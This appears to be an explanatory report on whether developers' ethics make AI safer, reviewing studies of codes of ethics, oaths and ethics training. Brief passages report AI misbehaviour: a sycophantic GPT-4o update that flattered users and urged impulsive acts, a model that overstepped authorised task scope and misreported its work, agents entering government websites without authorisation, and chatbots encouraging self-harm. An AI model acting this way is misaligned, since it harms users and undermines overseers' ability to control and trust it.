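# Do the ethics of individual developers make AI safer?

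## What would count as evidence that developers' ethics make AI safer?

Developer ethics is the moral knowledge, motives and habits that people bring to building AI systems. A developer is anyone whose decisions shape such a system, including engineers, researchers and product managers. Universities teach courses in developer ethics and professional bodies write codes of conduct, partly in the hope that more ethical developers will build systems that do less harm. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it is hard to study because many steps lie between one person's ethics and whether a system causes harm.

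A decision that OpenAI made in April 2025 shows the steps. The company had an update ready for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update did well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. But some of the in-house experts who chat with each model before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had to decide whether to hold the update back because of those impressions alone, and chose to ship it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Three days after the launch, OpenAI began to withdraw the update, and it later described the launch as "the wrong call".

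### From noticing a problem to avoiding harm

A tester's ethics can protect people in a case like this only if six things happen. She has to notice that something is wrong, judge what ought to be done, want to do it more than she wants a smooth launch, and then do it, which may mean raising the problem again with a manager who has stopped listening. The company then has to decide differently because of her, and that decision has to prevent harm.

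The first four links are moral sensitivity, moral judgement, moral motivation and moral character. They come from the four-component model of moral behaviour that the psychologist James Rest set out in the 1980s. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* defines sensitivity to include understanding the chain of cause and effect that leads to the harm, and character includes persisting as well as acting. Narvaez (2017), who developed the model further with Rest, treats the components as skills that a novice can learn.

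*The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024) reports that You and Bebeau tested dental students on all four components of ethical behaviour and found that competence in one did not go with competence in another. The correlations ran from −.08 to .34, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. So a course that improves students' judgement may not give them more courage to act on it. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* builds on an argument by Jones (1991) that features of the moral issue itself, which he called moral intensity, also help determine what people decide. If he is right, a result about padded expense claims may not carry over to decisions about a dangerous model.

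In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The problems they did notice and report did not change the company's decision.

An example with invented numbers shows how rarely a tester's ethics might prevent harm, because several steps must all succeed. Suppose she notices half of the serious problems, judges 80 percent of those correctly, wants to act on 80 percent of what remains and does act on half of that. Suppose also that the company heeds a quarter of her warnings, and that half of the resulting delays prevent the harm. Her ethics then prevent harm in 2 percent of the serious problems. Training that raises her noticing from 50 to 75 percent would increase that figure to 3 percent, while a company that heeded half of her warnings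 instead of a quarter would increase it to 4 percent. Multiplying the rates is too simple, since the steps affect one another. For example, a tester who has watched managers ignore five warnings will probably look less hard for a sixth problem.

### Individuals, employers and outside rules

Codes of ethics, training and hiring for character work on the individual, and so on the first four links. Employers set pay, targets and procedures, and their leaders show by example what gets rewarded. These influences most directly affect the company's decision, but they may also affect whether developers notice an ethical issue at all. *Chinese insurance agents in "bad barrels"* examines how ethical leadership and an ethical climate relate to agents' ability to recognise an ethical issue. Outside the company, law, inspection and liability change what it stands to lose.

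OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode mostly by changing company procedures. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings, even when A/B test results look good.

In September 2026 the same company made the opposite decision. It held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its own researchers had voiced, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The researchers' ethics may have contributed to the decision, but they also had test results to support their concerns. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it kept to the authorised scope of a task and how it reported what it had done. OpenAI had also paused training of its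 most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Staff concern, company procedure and outside pressure all favoured holding the model back, so we can't tell from this event alone which of them led to the decision.

An earlier delay looks more like the result of procedure, though the procedure still depended on someone running the tests honestly. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold in its own written framework.

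### Why most studies stop early in the chain

A safety outcome is a harm, or a measured hazard, that an AI system causes or avoids. Most research on professional ethics instead measures intermediate outcomes, such as test answers, stated intentions or adopted practices. Bebeau's *The defining issues test and the four component model* reviewed studies of how professional education affects ethical development and found that most assess only moral judgement. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management*, a review of research on how speech and language therapists treat swallowing disorders, found plenty of research on recognising and reasoning through dilemmas, but little on motivation or action.

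Part of the reason is the sample size required. In the example of the invented tester, if each person in a study faced one problem, researchers would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise in noticing from 50 to 75 percent, by the usual statistical standard. They would need about 3,800 in each group to detect the resulting rise in prevented harm, from 2 to 3 percent. Controlled experiments of any size are rare in research on responsible AI work (company activity meant to find and reduce the harms of AI products). Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, counted two among 161 studies.

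Intermediate outcomes are still useful evidence, but finding no effect on them is more informative than finding one. A code of ethics that doesn't change what people say they would do is unlikely to change what they do under a deadline. If it does change what they say, the effect could still be lost at any of several steps between stated intentions and safer AI.

### Why harms are hard to count

The harms that worry many AI safety researchers most, such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, have not happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the analysis of such risks as working with limited empirical precedent. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, its rate could be as high as 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. A hundred releases without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a risk as high as 3 percent per release.

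Self-driving cars faced the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Reliability is even harder to demonstrate in AI alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals people intend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that the field has no base rates, the systems keep changing, and nobody has a workable list of the ways they could fail.

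*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. If better developer ethics cut the hazard by a fifth, the probability would fall to about 9 percent. In both cases a year without a catastrophe is by far the most likely result, so anyone who observed one would learn almost nothing about whether the ethics had helped. The paper also notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and research on developer ethics is presumably no further along.

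Lesser harms happen often enough to count, but the available counts are incomplete and skewed. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes such figures as severe underestimates. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) explains that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world.

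Even a complete count of AI incidents would mislead, because, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), raw totals mix up how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given use does harm. As an example, they estimate that when Americans turned to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60 percent to 33 percent. Someone who looked only at the AI Incident Database, which had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous to use. The estimate is rough,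 since it applies OpenAI's own figures to every company's chatbots, and the researchers' model gives a weight of only 59 percent to the conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) makes similar corrections, dividing self-driving car incidents by miles driven and using search trends to adjust for bursts of public attention.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public and most not known to have caused real-world harm. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests on their models, and the more they run, the more misbehaviour they find. This makes incident counts harder to use as evidence. One would hope that ethical developers look hard for misbehaviour and report it honestly, so an ethics programme that worked could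 easily raise the count.

Safety benchmarks, which test a model on a fixed set of prompts, avoid the reporting problem. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that they measure resistance to specific prompts, which people then mistake for safety in general.

Frauds and workplace injuries are common enough to count, so research in finance and workplace safety can trace the effects of people's ethics further towards actual harm than research on AI can. But applying those findings to AI means guessing whether they transfer.

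### Research designs and statistical terms

A vignette study asks people what they would do in a described situation. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises one by McNamara and colleagues. They gave software dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers to see whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, influenced their decisions. Researchers can control nearly everything in such a study, but they can't tell from it whether people would really do what they say.

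A field experiment randomises people who are doing real or realistic work. A company could choose at random which release teams take an ethics course, then count how many failed safety tests each team reruns. Where nobody will assign people at random, researchers look for a natural experiment, a comparison that an outside change makes possible. If a licensing body adds an ethics paper to its exam, they can compare people who qualified just before the change with those who qualified just after.

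Both designs guard against selection effects, which are differences caused by who joined a group rather than by what happened to them there. Engineers who volunteer for an ethics course were probably already more careful than those who don't, so if we simply compared the two groups, we would mistake that care for an effect of the course.

An effect size is the size of a difference or relationship. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If trained engineers average 75 on a test, untrained ones average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5, and the average trained engineer scores higher than about 69 percent of the untrained. A correlation shows how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two have in common, so even the highest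 correlation among the dental students, .34, means they share only about 12 percent.

Odds ratios are easy to misread. Suppose 80 percent of trained engineers report a fault and 60 percent of untrained ones do. The odds of reporting are 4 to 1 for trained engineers and 1.5 to 1 for untrained ones, so the odds ratio is 2.7, but trained engineers are only a third more likely to report the fault.

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person refused or left. If an engineer refuses to sign off a release and a colleague signs it that afternoon, her refusal was a real act, but it did not change the product.

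### Kinds of evidence, nearest to safety first

Nearness to a safety outcome is a separate matter from reliability. A careful field experiment on fault reports can deserve more trust than a loose comparison of two companies' accident records. With that caution, the kinds of evidence run in this order:

1. Harm per use of an AI system, compared between groups of developers whose ethics differ because of a lottery or an outside change.
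2. Measured hazards in a finished system, such as how often it tries to leave a sealed test environment, with the same tests and the same number of runs on each side.
3. Company decisions, such as a delayed release, where records show what changed the managers' minds.
4. Conduct at work: failed tests rerun, problems reported, sign-offs refused.
5. What people say they would do, in vignette studies and surveys.
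6. Scores on tests of moral judgement, and attitudes towards ethics.

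## Do codes of ethics and oaths change professionals' decisions?

Researchers can inexpensively give a code of ethics or an oath to a random half of a group, so codes and oaths are easier to study than most influences on a developer's conduct. But nearly all the evidence concerns either what people say they would do or how honestly they behave in a short game for small sums of money.

### An experiment with the ACM code

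The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes its code as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code influences decisions. The participants were 63 undergraduates on a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in America with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text in another tab.

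Everyone then answered 11 vignettes, choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Six came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, such as how to handle collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Two others resembled famous scandals. In one, a developer could take work data home on a personal drive, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took its code home before leaving for a rival. The other was about building software to evade a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that cut their pollution only when they detected an inspection.

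The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The results did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company.

These were the answers to the Volkswagen vignette:

| Group | Would build the software (A) | Unsure | Chose the other option (B) |
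|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the code (29) | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Students without it (34) | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals with the code (49) | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals without it (56) | 21 | 3 | 32 |

The paper labels these options only A and B, but its other results show that A meant building the software. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would build it. Only 16 students chose anything other than B, so at least three of those 19 chose B, which therefore can't have meant building it.

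Forty percent of the professionals said they would build the cheat. The share was slightly higher among those who had the code of ethics (43 percent) than among those who did not (38 percent).

The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to their employer. The experiment therefore measured only what the code adds to that general statement, not its whole effect. Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. In the Waymo one, 84 percent of the professionals in each group chose to stay late at work rather than take the data home.

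McNamara and colleagues did find that students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal gave better answers. None of the 19 who mentioned it would build the software, while 12 of the other 44 would (p = .013). They suggested that developers may decide better if they can see the parallel with a notorious case, and Anandayuvaraj (2022), reviewing the paper, proposed using such stories as lessons.

That may be right, but this correlation is weak support for it. Students weren't randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow news of software scandals may care more about ethics in the first place. The question about news stories also came after the vignettes, so a student who had just agreed to build the cheat had a reason to keep quiet about the scandal. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it, although most were over 40 and many more must have heard of it, so the question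 may mainly have picked out people who were willing to write a comment. The result is also fragile, because if one of the 19 had chosen to build the software, the p-value would have been about .09, above the usual cut-off of .05. A better test would give a random half of the participants the Volkswagen story first, then ask everyone about a different kind of cheating.

### What the experiment could have missed

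The strength of the null result as evidence depends on the study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. For a choice that about half of people make, with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.25/49 + 0.25/56), or 9.8 percentage points. The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 27 points. For the smaller groups of students, the difference would have to be 35 points to have the same chance of being detected.

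Those figures apply to a single test. McNamara and colleagues ran 11 tests in each sample and rightly corrected for this, since running more tests produces more false positives. If the code affected only one vignette, the correction would raise the detectable difference among professionals to about 36 points.

The experiment therefore rules out only large effects. In the Volkswagen vignette, the share of professionals willing to build the software was 5 percentage points higher with the code of ethics, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 points lower to 24 points higher. These answers are compatible with a code of ethics that reduces the number willing to build the software by a third.

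On another vignette, about the responsibility to report, 34 percent of the professionals without the code chose option B, compared with 18 percent of those with it. The students differed in the same direction, with 29 percent choosing it without the code and 17 percent with it. The gap may well be due to chance, since a study with 11 vignettes could easily produce one like it. But a moderate real effect would look about the same in a study of this size.

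Two other studies had similar results. McNamara and colleagues had modelled their experiment on Cleek and Leonard's *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (1998), a survey of 150 business students whose decisions did not depend on a code either. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 225 IT students and professionals. They presented the ACM code in multimedia form and also found no significant difference between the two groups' answers. If the groups were about equal in size, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 19 points on a two-option question, which is smaller than 27 but still large. The researchers called their intervention passive and recommended testing more active ones.

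One explanation for these results is that codes are too general. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, reports that many critics consider codes too abstract to make a real difference to decisions. The German research institute bidt argues in *Codes of ethics for software development* that codes cannot resolve the conflicts between values that come up in practice, and proposes discussing ethical questions during development instead. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, for example, needed to know whether a vague impression should outweigh good A/B results. A code could have reminded them to avoid harm, but no general principle settles that question.

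### Company codes and enforcement

An employer can enforce a code more strongly than a professional association can, because it can dismiss people who break it. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies of whether companies' codes work. About 35 percent of the studies found that they do, 16 percent found a weak effect, 33 percent found no significant relationship and 14 percent had mixed results. One study found that a code could be counterproductive.

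Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. Questionnaires gave more positive results than other research, especially when researchers asked people whether their own company's code worked. In one survey, 91 percent of managers were satisfied with theirs. Studies of students tended to be more negative, and Kaptein and Schwartz object that many of them have people read a code and make decisions immediately afterwards, which is a crude model of how a code might influence anyone. The same objection applies to the ACM experiments. (Kaptein had himself helped more than 40 companies to develop codes, so he had some stake in the question, though the review is hard on favourable studies too.)

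Another argument is that codes can hardly work at all, because the people who most need a code will not follow it and the rest already know what they ought to do (John Ladd, 1985, quoted in the review). This leaves out employees who know what they ought to do but are afraid to do it. A code might help them by giving them something to point to when they refuse.

In 1982, Ford and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their boss had made a serious error in a report, which showed a large profit for a project that would only break even. The boss wanted them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some participants learned that the company's code granted amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth, while others learned that it had no provision for such a case. The decisions of the two groups differed by only 3 percent, and Ford and colleagues concluded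 that codes are not very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that a manager has more influence than a code. That seems fair, but it gives little reason to hope that a code will protect people from their managers.

Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective data, such as records of misconduct, and these also have problems. Mathews compared 485 American manufacturers and found that a code had at most a slight, non-significant effect on how often federal regulators took action against a company. But companies that expect legal trouble have an extra reason to adopt a code, which could hide a real benefit. At Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, damage to company vehicles fell by 25 percent in the six months after a code was introduced. This study is unusual in measuring actual harm, but it only compared damage before and after the code at one airport,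 so the damage might have fallen anyway.

*The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) is a meta-analysis of 36 studies. Codes were associated with slightly more ethical judgements (*d* = 0.19), intentions (0.28) and behaviour (0.20) among individuals. An effect of 0.20 means that the average person with a code behaves more ethically than about 58 percent of people without one.

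This is consistent with the null results for the ACM code. On a vignette where half of people would otherwise choose the ethical option, an effect of 0.20 would raise that share to about 58 percent. Detecting that change reliably would take about 600 people in each group, far more than any of the three experiments had.

However, the true effect of codes may be smaller than 0.20. Only 27 percent of the studies in the meta-analysis assigned people to groups at random, and 86 percent relied on what people reported about themselves or their companies. Most of the non-randomised studies compared people who already had a code with people who didn't, and employers that adopt codes probably differ in other ways. A code may also change who works somewhere. *Beyond Adoption* (2026), a study of codes of conduct in open-source software projects, found that projects with a code attracted more new contributors,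 but more of their existing contributors stopped contributing in the short term. If something similar happens in companies, some of a code's apparent effect on behaviour comes from changes in who works there.

Several findings suggest that enforcement matters more than the text. Laczniak and Inderrieden had students work through a manager's in-tray and found that codes made a difference only when they came with sanctions. Schell-Busey found that mentioning enforcement in vignettes had an effect of 0.38 on intentions, larger than the effect of a code itself. But this figure is based on three estimates, and its confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.76. In two studies where people rated how far their company enforced its code, the correlation between these ratings and better company behaviour was .14.

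Across five survey studies, companies whose top managers were rated as more supportive of ethics also behaved better, with a correlation of .23. But when an experimenter randomly varied whether a vignette mentioned such support, mentioning it had almost no effect on judgements (0.02) or intentions (0.01). Schell-Busey thinks the experiments missed the effect because they treated support as either present or absent, when it comes in degrees. That is possible, and the experimental figures come from a single researcher's work. But people who think well of their employer may rate both its managers and its conduct highly, which would produce a correlation even if the managers' support changed nothing.

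In *Toward Effective Codes*, Kaptein (2011) tried to separate the effect of having a code from the effect of what a company does with it. He looked at the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into the organisation's work. Together, these explained 32 percent of the variation in observed unethical behaviour, while the existence of a code alone explained very little. He also found conditions in which codes made things worse. An earlier survey by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, found that a code with no other support was associated with worse perceptions of ethical conduct at work, and a code backed by training and an ethics office with better ones. Employees who see managers ignore a code may well conclude that it exists to protect the company if something goes wrong.

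### Moral reminders and oaths

A developer may read a company's code of ethics once, on joining, and never think of it again. Some psychologists have tried reminding people of moral standards when they are tempted. In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely published an experiment in which students recalled either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, then solved number puzzles for money. Some students reported their own scores, so they could cheat. Among these, students who had recalled the commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than those who had recalled books, apparently because they cheated less.

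The result became famous but failed to replicate. In 2018, Verschuere and colleagues published a replication in which 25 laboratories followed the same protocol. In the main analysis of 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed on average 0.11 more puzzles than those who recalled books. The confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out anything like the original effect.

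The evidence on the timing of a promise proved even weaker. In 2012 Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the start instead of the end. Some government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same researchers and others reported six further experiments, with more than 5,700 participants, in which signing first made no difference. The following year the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated data in the original paper's field experiment, on the mileage customers reported to a car insurer, and the journal retracted the paper.

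Oaths have done better. Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024). As Young describes the game in *The Psychologist*, participants earned money by completing online tasks, then declared their earnings and paid 35 percent tax on the amount they declared. They could under-report without consequences. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the tax paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the most effective one nearly halved tax evasion.

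The experiment had nearly 1,000 people per condition on average, roughly 20 times as many as each group of professionals in the ACM study. A study as small as the ACM one would probably not have detected the effect of even the best of these oaths. Some of the 11 oaths that had no significant effect may also have had an effect too small for this experiment to detect.

The oaths differed in content and about half had no detectable effect, so wording evidently matters. Aarhus BSS's *A promise is not just a promise* quotes Zickfeld as calling wording and implementation "crucial". But both experts and laypeople failed to predict which oaths would work best, though the experts came closer. A company that wanted its staff to take an oath would therefore do better to try several versions than to have a committee choose the most impressive one. People in the experiment made their promise shortly before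 they had a chance to lie. The failed signing experiments suggest that moving a signature from the bottom of a form to the top adds nothing, but neither line of research shows how long a promise's effect lasts.

IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) gives the Dutch Banker's Oath as an example and describes the results of research on oaths in general as mixed. Bank employees in the Netherlands have had to take the oath since 2015, and they can face disciplinary proceedings if they break the accompanying rules of conduct. Because the oath is compulsory, researchers have no comparable group of unsworn Dutch bankers, and if conduct has improved since 2015, other reforms after the financial crisis could be responsible. Researchers could remind a random half of bankers of the oath just before a decision, but that would measure the effect of the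 reminder. People usually take a professional oath only once, and a banker who swore it years ago and has forgotten the words might behave quite differently.

The tax game also differs from most decisions in AI development because every player knew what they had earned and only had to decide whether to report it truthfully. The GPT-4o testers reported their doubts honestly, and an honesty oath would not have helped them identify sycophancy. An oath seems more likely to help where a developer knows the truth and is tempted to distort it, for example when deciding whether to mention a failed run in a safety report. A company could test this by asking a random half of its evaluators to make a specific promise at the top of each report, then checking the reports against the logs.

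## Does ethics training change conduct or only test answers?

Ethics training lasts longer than reading a code or taking an oath, and a good teacher can have people practise decisions as well as hear about principles. But most researchers who evaluate ethics training test people soon after the course, while they still remember which answers the teacher wanted. An unusual study of American investment advisers instead looked at records of misconduct from the years after they qualified.

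### The investment advisers' exam

Americans who sell securities must pass further exams before they can also sell investment advice. One of these, the Series 66, covers rules and ethics, including an adviser's duty to put clients' interests first, and technical material such as the theory of capital markets. Rules and ethics made up 80 percent of the exam through 2009. In 2010, after calls for more technical training, the association of securities regulators that designs the exam cut their share to 50 percent, which created a natural experiment.

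Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter's *Can ethics be taught?* (2020) found that advisers who had passed the older version were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct than colleagues who had passed the newer one. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and sales representatives between 2007 and 2017 (MIT Sloan, *Can ethics be taught?*, 2019). The researchers took most of their misconduct data from BrokerCheck, a public database. They looked there for records including customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals and criminal proceedings (Ethics Unwrapped, *Can ethics be taught*). The data therefore omit undetected fraud and may include unfounded complaints.

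The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year. Suppose six advisers in a bank's Denver office in 2014 had passed the older exam and four had passed the newer one. All ten had the same managers and sales targets, so these can't explain a difference between the two groups. The comparison may understate the exam's effect. If the older exam led some advisers to avoid dishonest firms, comparing colleagues within a firm would miss that benefit.

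A harder problem is that everyone who passed the older exam did so earlier than those who passed the newer one. The researchers controlled for experience. This helps because people have worked in the industry for an average of five years when they pass, so two colleagues with eight years' experience may have taken different versions. But the one who passed the older exam will still have held the qualification for longer, and will have studied for it before or during the financial crisis rather than after it.

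People may also have chosen which version of the exam they took. Those who were weak at the technical material had more reason than others to take it in late 2009. Early employers could also distort the comparison. An adviser whose first firm tolerated misconduct may keep its habits for years, so if more of the older group had started at well-run firms, some of the exam's apparent effect would come from what those firms had taught. Ethics Unwrapped reports that the researchers took "heroic measures" to control for upbringing, gender and formative career experiences. Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that selection into the qualification did not fully explain the result.

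The exam made the most difference to the least experienced advisers, and little or none to those who had already committed misconduct or had spent several years in the industry. This pattern supports the view that the exam affected conduct, because if the older group had just been a more honest generation, the gap should have appeared among experienced advisers too.

The older exam might have worked only by teaching people rules they would otherwise have broken by accident. To check this, the researchers looked at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which anyone should know are wrong. Advisers who had passed the older exam committed fewer of these as well. The researchers inferred that the exam had changed what advisers regarded as acceptable. That is plausible, but weeks of studying the rules may also remind people that regulators enforce them, and fear of getting caught can reduce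 misconduct without making anyone more ethical. MIT Sloan quotes Sutherland as saying that training can make an adviser's reputation more valuable and misconduct more distressing.

The effect was weaker at firms where misconduct was common, perhaps because misconduct spreads between colleagues.

### How much misconduct the exam prevented

Misconduct is rare, so a difference of a quarter amounts to few cases. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, reports that about 8 percent of advisers and representatives have misconduct on their records, accumulated over whole careers. In an earlier study of the same database, Egan, Matvos and Seru found that about 0.6 percent of advisers had new misconduct recorded in a typical year. If that was the rate among people who took the newer exam, the rate among those who took the older one would be 0.45 percent, or 15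 fewer offenders a year for every 10,000 advisers.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small in one year, researchers would need about 36,000 advisers in each group. No classroom study comes close. By a standard conversion, a reduction of a quarter in the odds of an event corresponds to Cohen's *d* of only about 0.16, which would look disappointing in an evaluation of a course. But the change only altered the mix of questions in an exam that people had to take anyway, so the older mix cost little except some technical knowledge. (That knowledge may have had its own benefits. Sutherland notes that the study did not assess whether more technical training led to better advice.)

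The exam also seems to have affected where advisers were willing to work. After news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts, its advisers who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave. Walsh reports in *Can ethics be taught?* that advisers with the older exam were 6.5 percent more likely to leave firms heading for major scandals. If 100 in every 1,000 advisers with the newer exam left such a firm, about 107 in every 1,000 with the older one would. A regulator could use these departures as an early warning, but they may not help the firm's remaining clients, since the advisers who left were probably among those least willing to cheat them.

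This is a single study of one change to one exam. Hafrey, who lectures on leadership and ethics at MIT Sloan, told Walsh he was delighted with the results but thought they could serve as a model for other industries only if they were reproducible.

### Knowledge, reasoning and behaviour

Studies of ethics courses are much more numerous, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. In 2017 Watts and colleagues combined evaluations of ethics courses for scientists. The average effects, as Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, report them, were:

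| What the test measured | Average effect (*d*) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.78 | 27 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 47 |
| Moral judgement | 0.25 | 13 |

The average person who has taken an ethics course knows more than about 78 percent of people who have not, but shows better moral judgement than only 60 percent of them.

Combining these outcomes can be misleading. Watts and colleagues found an average effect of 0.61 for courses of under 8 hours, compared with 0.39 for courses of 16 hours or more. Katsarov and colleagues offer a better explanation for this gap than course length. Many short courses probably tested whether students remembered facts, which is easy to improve, while the long ones more often tested judgement, which takes time to develop.

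Katsarov and colleagues therefore analysed each outcome separately, using 75 effects from 30 studies. The most effective courses got students emotionally involved in working out how they themselves would deal with a problem. Detached discussion of cases, which many teachers consider the gold standard, was significantly less effective. Teaching ethical standards improved knowledge, but for other outcomes the successful courses tended not to cover standards. That fits the ACM code's failure to change people's answers to vignettes. This analysis is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody assigned teaching methods at random, and teachers who use role play may be better in other ways.

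None of these figures measures how people behaved at work. Even the category that Katsarov and colleagues call "behaviour" includes planned behaviour, moral courage and people's confidence that they can act well. A student who says she would report a colleague's invented data counts towards it, whether or not she ever does.

The business literature is less encouraging. Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009), in *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, combined studies of 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on perceptions, behaviour and awareness. Ethical Systems' *Teaching ethics* describes a study by Simha, Armstrong and Albert (2012) that measured students' attitudes and conduct separately. Business ethics teaching combined with training made students disapprove more of cheating, but neither the teaching nor the training had a significant effect on how much they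 cheated.

### Why courses without a comparison group look better

Many evaluators test students before and after a course and credit the course with the whole improvement. But people tend to do better on a test the second time, because they have seen the questions. They may also have learned something elsewhere in the meantime. And the weakest students often drop out, which raises the average even if nobody has learned anything.

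Suppose students average 60 before a course and 70 after it, with a standard deviation of 10. The course appears to have an effect of 1.0 standard deviations. If similar students who took no course went from 60 to 66, then the course added only 4 points, an effect of 0.4. Without the second group, researchers could wrongly attribute the other 6 points to the course.

*Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, a systematic review, found that fewer than half of its studies had a comparison group and only eight followed students up later. *How Do We Know What Works?* (Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, 2016) examined evaluations of 380 training programmes and noted that the effects vary considerably between programmes. Some of that variation may come from the evaluations, since *Ethics Interventions*, a review for a Canadian business school, found that the evaluation method can change the verdict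 on a programme. It also found that extra-curricular programmes did best, but students choose whether to attend those, so a selection effect could explain some of their success.

A course on conflicts of interest in science shows why follow-up matters. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* (2025) reports a large gain in participants' knowledge, with the median score rising from 2 to 4. Right after the course, participants also said they were less likely to accept corporate funding, with the median answer falling from 3 to 2. At follow-up the median was back at 3, although a test comparing each person's answer with their earlier one still detected some reduction. The statistics imply only about 16 participants, and nobody checked whether they later accepted corporate funding.

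Randomisation gives a study a comparison group but doesn't ensure that it measures conduct. Bruton, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, randomly assigned 201 people to a short writing task about ethical consistency or to a control task, then asked about their attitudes towards 15 questionable practices. Even a strong effect on those attitudes would not have shown that the writing task changed conduct.

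### Research-integrity courses that did nothing, or did harm

American research funders began to require integrity training in the early 1990s, after serious cases of misconduct. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (2023) reports that Kalichman, who has studied for years whether the training works, concluded that we still don't know.

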